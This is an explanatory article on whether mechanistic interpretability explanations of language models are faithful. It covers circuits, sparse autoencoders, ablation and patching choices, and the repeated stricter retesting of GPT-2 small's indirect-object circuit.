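# Faithfulness of mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour

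## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what makes it faithful

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, try to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from data. Because people don't write the weights by hand, they don't know in advance what procedure the weights carry out. Most of this research studies language models, which take in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. After "the capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" the highest score. A mechanistic explanation of that output describes which parts of the network identified the country, which parts supplied the city, and how the result of one step reached the next.

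Such an account can be wrong even if it predicts "Paris" every time. It is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation that produces the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, says that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses about networks as conclusions, and that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones.

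### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out their arithmetic. For every token position a transformer holds a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. These numbers, and all the others that the network computes between input and output, are its activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer $\ell$ adds to it twice:

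$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Writing out all the layers gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

so the state at any depth is the encoded input plus everything that earlier components have added. This running sum is the residual stream. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) The sum is convenient for explanation, because a researcher can split the final state into one contribution per component and ask which of them raised the score for "Paris".

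Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads working side by side. From the residual stream a head computes three vectors for every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at position $t'$ to get a weight:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

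The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result at position $t$. A head could thus carry information about "France" to the position of "is".

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, which means it multiplies by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the layer's neurons, which usually far outnumber the $d$ entries of the residual stream.

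Because every component takes its input from the running sum, any component can affect all later ones. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers credit with a behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a small transformer, with two attention layers and no MLPs, continuing the sequence A B C A B. An early head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. A later head, working at the second B, uses this information to attend to the position of C and raises the score for C. This explanation is a specific claim about two heads and the link between them. Researchers have also proposed circuits with many more parts, including one for identifying the indirect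 object of a sentence.

Two kinds of experiment bear on such claims. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. In both cases the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

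where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the substituted activation and $M$ is some number computed from the output. A common choice for $M$ is the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Sharkey and colleagues describe a simple case. Run the model on "the capital of Italy is", store one component's activation, insert it into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, the component carries something that differs between the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect what the prompts have in common, for instance that the answer should be a city.

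### Superposition and learned dictionaries

Heads and neurons are parts that the model's designers chose, and they are not necessarily the variables the model computes with. A feature is a variable that the model represents and uses. Features do not seem to correspond one-to-one with neurons, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions ($m \gg d$, for $m$ features and $d$ dimensions). A $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature is a direction and only a few are active on any one input, the small overlaps between them do little harm. Each neuron then takes part in representing many features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still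 a hypothesis for large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when the features do not outnumber the neurons.

The usual tool for pulling features out of superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to explain. It has an encoder and a decoder:

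$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$$

The input $h$ is an activation vector from one place in the model, and $\hat h$ is the attempt to rebuild it. The vector $z$ is several times longer than $h$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that latent's direction in activation space. Training minimises

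$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets, penalises the total size of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. Penalising the number of active latents would target sparsity more directly, but the gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. With the penalty on size, the autoencoder could lower its loss by shrinking every latent and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, without becoming any sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one.

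This loss does not measure what later layers do with the activation. A latent can therefore lower the loss without being a variable the model uses, which is a good reason to distinguish "latent" from "feature".

A transcoder is the same device with a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer, $h^{\text{in}}$, and predicts the layer's output, $h^{\text{out}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h^{\text{out}} - (W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})$$

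An SAE describes a single state of the model, whereas a transcoder describes how a layer turns one state into the next and can therefore replace that layer. A model with some of its layers replaced by transcoders is called a replacement model. But the transcoder's loss also measures only how closely its output matches the layer's, so even when the error is small, its latents may compute that output differently from the layer.

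### Same outputs, different computation

Sorting programs illustrate the problem. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. A counting sort for whole numbers from 0 to 99 tallies how many times each number appears, then writes out each number that many times in ascending order, without comparing any two numbers in the list. The two programs give identical outputs on every list of whole numbers in that range. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks identical output as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms give the same outputs on any finite set of inputs.

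Suppose a researcher explains the counting program as insertion sort. Tests that check only outputs can't refute this explanation if they use only numbers from 0 to 99. Insertion sort would also sort a list containing 250, but the program has no tally for 250 and crashes or drops the number. The researcher could find the error without such an input by looking inside the program. Halfway through a run, its memory holds tallies rather than a partly sorted list, and adding one to the tally for 2 puts an extra 2 in the output, which can't happen in insertion sort because it keeps no tallies.

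Explanations of networks run the same risk. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes how a ten-edge circuit might agree with the full model on the one test prompt but compute a vastly different function on others. Adding edges could then make the circuit match the model better overall but worse on that prompt. A good score on a single input is therefore weak evidence that the circuit matches the model on other inputs.

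*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines this difference formally. It uses "behavioural faithfulness" for a match between the outputs of an explanation and a model, though "behavioural match" is a less confusing name. An explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model $M$ over a data distribution $D$ to the extent that the intermediate activations $s_i$ that follow from $E$ at each layer $i$ closely match the model's own activations $x_i$ on inputs from $D$. The definition draws on the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue is unique. The insertion-sort explanation is not explanatorily faithful by this definition, because it predicts a partly sorted list where the memory holds tallies.

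The definition sets no threshold for "closely". It also covers only inputs from $D$, so it would not by itself protect anyone from the 250. Activations can also match for the wrong reason. If two quantities always rise and fall together on $D$, an explanation that names either one will yield the right values, though the model may use only one of them. Later in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that the explanation's causal structure fit the model's at each stage. Testing this requires intervening on the model, because agreement on recorded activations cannot establish it.

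A definition of faithfulness also has to set how closely an explanation must match the network. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that the intuitive notion of "the same algorithm" cannot be precisely defined. It discusses one very strict notion, which requires the same states, starting states and transitions. No short description of a network would meet that standard, so working definitions have to be looser. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to an error measure and a range of data that the interpreter chooses. Measuring the error on natural inputs tests whether the explanation agrees with the model's ordinary behaviour, and measuring it on data from interventions tests whether the explanation identifies the causes correctly. A claim of faithfulness that omits the range and the measure is hard to assess.

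### Plausibility, completeness and simplicity

An explanation can have other virtues that are easy to mistake for faithfulness, such as plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that faithfulness comes in degrees.

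A very common way to interpret a neuron or a latent is to collect the inputs that activate it most and name what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this method often yields plausible names for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space as well. They also cite a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues report that annotators found dramatically different meanings in the same directions of the same model, depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

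An explanation is complete to the extent that it accounts for the behaviour. A description of the A B C A B circuit that covered the first head correctly but omitted the second would be true but incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a test of completeness that replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with values drawn from a baseline distribution and checks whether the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Because such tests score the output, passing one still shows only a behavioural match, though the test is more demanding than comparing outputs when the network runs unmodified.

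Simplicity tends to conflict with faithfulness. The full list of a model's weights is a perfectly faithful description, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know a network completely at the level of its arithmetic and can measure every activation exactly, but lack an account of the algorithm. Such an account has to leave out detail. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand, and that a stronger sparsity penalty may make the units of a dictionary look cleaner while losing information that a causally faithful account needs. An explanation's simplicity also depends on who reads it, so simplicity is a poor guide to what the model does.

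No test measures faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Information that is present and information that is used

An easy way to look for a variable inside a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a parallel with human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. Language models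 likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting the philosopher Harding, set three conditions for a pattern of activations $h(x)$ to count as representing a property $Z$. *Information* requires that $h(x)$ and $Z$ share enough mutual information for a probe to detect $Z$. *Use* requires that removing this information through an intervention makes the model worse at its task. *Misrepresentation* requires that patching in activations from an input that has $Z$ predictably makes the model more likely to mistake the present input for one that has $Z$. For example, a model reading about France might answer as if the text were about Italy. The third condition is valuable because a drop in performance can have many causes, including general damage to the model, while a specific, predicted mistake is less likely to happen by accident.

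A component that the model uses may still do something other than what the explanation attributes to it. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a certain song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions further along, so its effect was a poor measure of what the silenced region contributed. Ablating an attention head can mislead in a similar way, because later components can partly compensate for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they attribute to a component, and to derive from it which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

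### A ladder of claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims of this kind using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round refusal.

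| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change refusal? | Intervening here alters refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
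| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, which change would have led to refusal? | On this run, the change would have caused refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

For an activation $h$ and output $y$, association compares $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$. Intervention concerns $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, the distribution of outputs after a researcher sets the activation to $\tilde h$. A common mistake is to patch some components, see the behaviour change, and conclude that those components are the mechanism. The experiment shows that changing them is sufficient to shift the output on average. It does not show that the behaviour needs them or that no other set of components would work as well.

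The step from the second rung to the third is arguably smaller for networks than for patients in a drug trial. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical. This is a real advantage, but Joshi and colleagues insist that a counterfactual claim needs a model of what stays fixed under the change. A rerun also settles the matter for only one prompt, while most published claims are about a behaviour in general.

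Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how well the wording of papers matches their evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, extracted the claims and rated both the rung that each claim's method can reach and the rung that its wording implies. Probing counted as association and patching as intervention. Verbs such as "encodes" and "computes", and the definite article in "the circuit", counted as the top rung. Of the 185 claims that received a score, 53.5% were worded above their evidence (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%), 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

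These figures depend heavily on how one reads a verb. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 again with a single fixed prompt, it flagged 41.9%. Seven language models rated all the claims independently. Their agreement on the rung of the wording (Krippendorff's alpha, 0.56) fell short of the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set beforehand, though their agreement on the rung of the method reached 0.66. The paper's checklist for other researchers classes "X encodes Y" as association, two rungs below where the raters' codebook puts the same verb. The rating scheme ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes".

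A rate between two fifths and a bit over half still means that many sentences could lead a reader to believe more than the experiment supports. The rate is little evidence of whether the findings are true, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they used to calibrate the raters claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. On their scale, that claim was one or two rungs above what the paper's methods supported, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

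## Tests that switch off or swap parts of a circuit

The most tested language-model circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Several groups have since retested the circuit with stricter methods, and their results support it only in part.

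### The circuit for indirect objects

The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together, these heads carry out a short algorithm that finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues sort the heads into seven classes.

- Duplicate token heads, working at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
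- Induction heads, working at the second "John", use that copy to locate the first one, much as in the A B C A B example.
- S-inhibition heads carry the position to the end of the sentence and steer the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.
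- Backup name mover heads don't normally supply the answer, but start to do so when researchers knock out the regular name movers.

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced what one head sends to one later component with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people, and left the head's other routes unchanged. Three heads contributed most to the right answer. To check that these heads copy names, they gave each one the representation of a name, skipped the attention step, and looked at which tokens the output favoured. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is better evidence than a drop in performance, because it tests what the heads do as well as whether they matter.

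Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit against three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other head takes its average value over sentences with three unrelated names. Let $M$ be the whole model, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without the heads in $K$.

Their first criterion, which they call faithfulness, is that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This comparison covers only behaviour, so it can miss a large omission. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, and either one alone produces the right answer. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect match, although the model uses both.

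Completeness addresses this by requiring that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ stay small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In the example, taking $K$ to be the whole discovered circuit leaves nothing of the explanation, while the model still works. The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. When they built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit fails this test badly, and the sets that produce large gaps mix heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

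The third criterion, minimality, requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter. For each $v$, there must be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. This change was at least 1% of the original logit difference for every head, which is a low threshold given that the researchers could choose $K$ separately for each head.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's output, closer than the full circuit's 0.46. But it did much worse on completeness when heads were removed at random or class by class, so it leaves out more of what the model uses.

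### A score that can exceed one

Later papers often report the match as a normalised score. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define it as

$$\text{score} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the intact model's, and $b'$ is the model's with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and 1 means it performs as well as the intact one. The 87% above is a simpler ratio, $m/b$, which comes to nearly the same thing if the ablated model scores the two names about equally.

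To see how the score behaves, suppose the logit difference is 0.5 when every component is ablated. Some components together add 4 and others subtract 1 in total, so the intact model's logit difference is 3.5.

| What the circuit includes | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the support, all of the opposition | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| All of the support, none of the opposition | 4.5 | 1.33 |
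| Three quarters of the support, none of the opposition | 3.5 | 1.00 |

The second circuit scores above 1 because the parts it omits worked against the behaviour. The third gets a perfect score despite two mistaken omissions, because their effects cancel. A similar effect probably improved the score of the smaller IOI circuit, which lacks the negative name movers.

Some researchers avoid having to pick two answers by comparing the circuit's full output distribution with the model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A circuit that made "Mary" too likely would then score worse.

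### What replaces the missing part

When a researcher removes a component, later components still need some input in its place, and the choice of input affects what the test measures. Zero ablation supplies a vector of zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside most networks, and later components may depend on an activation's average value as a kind of constant, so removing it can break things unrelated to the task.

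Mean ablation supplies the average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies among them and keeps whatever they share. If the inputs are sentences about three unrelated people, the average loses track of which name occurred twice but still carries the information that a name should come next. Resample ablation supplies the value from one other input, usually a "corrupted" prompt that differs from the original in the detail under study. It too keeps what the prompts share, but it also brings in the other prompt's content. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation it got 0% right, well below the 33% of random guessing, because the substituted activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. (The people who proposed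 that circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so they had not claimed it was complete.)

Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge is necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, which replaces its value with an identical one. Both results are correct, but working out the positions is part of the task only under zero ablation. A circuit for a set of prompts is therefore not well defined until the researcher also specifies the ablation.

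A researcher who swaps activations in only one direction can miss components that the other direction would reveal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines noising as putting a corrupted activation into a normal run, which tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a normal activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one restores the behaviour. If both heads are needed, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does not restore it.

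### How automated searches choose edges

Wang and colleagues found their heads by hand. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP layers, so later researchers automated the search. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$ and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it tries the incoming edges one by one, replacing the activation on an edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge for good if

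$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that edge and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model continues with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

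ACDC is less reliable than this success suggests. If two edges are interchangeable, it deletes whichever it tries first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected the results, and they report that the results depended strongly on the choice of corrupted prompts and performance measure. ACDC also tends to miss parts that make the right answer less likely. In the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers when it optimised logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.

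ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the performance measure $L$ as a straight line near the normal run:

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

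Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on an edge in the normal and corrupted runs. The method keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. These scores can be poor estimates of the effects of real patching. Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, in a small model that completes Python documentation (the "docstring" task). The method still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

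Recovering a circuit that people found by hand is a dubious test of a method, because they may have got the circuit wrong. Hanna and colleagues argue for measuring a circuit's own score instead of its overlap with a known circuit, since two circuits can share most of their nodes and still perform differently. They also fixed a weakness in the straight-line estimate. If $L$ is flat at the normal activation, its slope there is zero and the edge looks unimportant, even when swapping the activation would change the output a lot. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over five points between the corrupted and the normal input. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, it gave circuits that scored as well as or better than those from the original method. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average on a later benchmark, MIB. Circuits found by real patching still sometimes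 score higher than those from either EAP-IG or the original method.

### How far the choice of test moves the score

Researchers testing a finished circuit face many of the same options, which Miller and colleagues organised into six choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then recomputed the IOI score for the same circuit with some of the choices changed.

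| Choice | Options | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, latents | Not varied |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Substantially higher with edges than with nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Lower with resample than with mean; not statistically significant for edges |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Lower when ablating at every position |
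| Direction | Noising or denoising | Not varied |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Not varied |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at those positions, which fits the original hypothesis best. The median score was then well over 100%, compared with the original 87%. Makou and colleagues found a related effect in other circuits. Apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept every outgoing edge of the selected nodes.

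The score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 89%, but the average of the two ratios is 138%. Averaging the ratios also gave substantially higher scores on the real data. The score rose with the number of sentences used to compute each mean activation, and it was higher for prompts that put the two names in one order than in the other. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

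These variations don't show that the circuit is an artefact, because some of them test its ability to do different things. But a score of 87% means little without the method used to measure it, and a threshold such as "at least 85%" means different things in different papers.

### Stricter tests of the same circuit

A high score also does not show how well a worse circuit would have done. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers whose correct circuits were already known. The other four were the IOI and greater-year circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and a circuit for continuing repeated sequences.

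Three of the tests are deliberately strict. For equivalence, the probability that the circuit outperforms the full model on a random prompt should be between 0.4 and 0.6. For independence, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be statistically independent of the intact model's performance. For minimality, deleting any edge of the circuit should damage performance more than deleting an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

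Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The repeated-sequence circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-year circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-year circuit's, with little effect on the match with the full model. This is consistent with the finding that every head matters, because a head can matter even if some of its edges don't.

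Even a weak leftover relation is enough to make a circuit fail the independence test. Passing the equivalence or independence test is limited evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. In easier comparisons, the IOI circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits did, even when those were 90% of the size of the whole model. So the circuit captures something real about the model, but it includes edges it doesn't need and leaves out information relevant to the task.

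Averages over prompts can hide cases where a circuit fails. To find such cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. In the worst pair, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the model's top answer was "Tiffany" while the circuit's was "them".

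That test was harsher than the original, because the corrupted prompts could mention a different place and object. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched places and objects, as earlier studies had done, the mean fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83, over 15 standard deviations above the mean. One prompt said that Stephen and Jacob were enjoying themselves at a house and ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model answered "Stephen", but the circuit confidently answered "Jacob", even though it is supposed to explain how the model avoids that mistake.

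Romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace produced especially bad results. One unconfirmed explanation, suggested by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, is that these contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The prompts used only eight objects, and four of the ten worst pairs in the harsher test involved a basketball. The greater-year circuit did better, and its top answer matched the model's even in that test's ten worst cases.

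Other work supports the broad outline of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had named every head that ACDC recovered for the task. They also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of the subject lowered it to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit. The claim that there is a single circuit to find has held up least well, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several that match the model with little overlap, one of them with only three edges.

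### Self-repair

All of these tests can mislead because changing one part of the network may change how the rest behaves. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over, so the heads that supply the answer looked almost irrelevant. Similarly, knocking out any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

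Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) weakened this explanation by reporting that later layers compensate for an ablated attention layer even in language models trained without dropout. It also describes late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token. If such a layer lowers the score by less when the score is already lower, it will partly cancel the effect of an ablation without containing a backup for the missing part.

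Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect on the right answer's logit with the drop in that logit when they ablate the head. If a head contributes 2.0 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) makes this comparison for individual heads in several models, looking at the 2% of tokens on which each head has the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers show self-repair, but the repair is imperfect.

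Backup heads make it hard to decide what belongs in a circuit. They contribute little in an undamaged run, so an account of how the model normally finds "Mary" could leave them out. That account would score worse on the completeness test, which compares the circuit and the model after both are damaged.

### Twelve neurons that matter for the wrong reason

Ablation can also overstate a component's role, and a 2026 demonstration shows how hard that is to rule out. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". After the researchers removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. The experiment shows that the group matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz,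 2026) examined what such a result leaves open, using smaller models and different neurons.

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, six by their measured effect on the answer and six by a gradient estimate, and then intervened on all 4,096 subsets of them at the last token of the prompt. The outcome measure was the logit difference, which Yavuz calls the margin.

The first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities, and its group of 12 neurons was convincing by the usual standards. Zero-ablating them cut the margin by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$) and carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, ablating the same neurons cut the margin by 24%.

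Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by only 0 to 1%. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical deviation of 0.12 from a typical size of 2.53. The answer depends on a roughly fixed signal from these neurons, which zero ablation removes. Nothing suggests that they carry information about Paris when the question is about France. The random-neuron control could not show this, because it only tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others.

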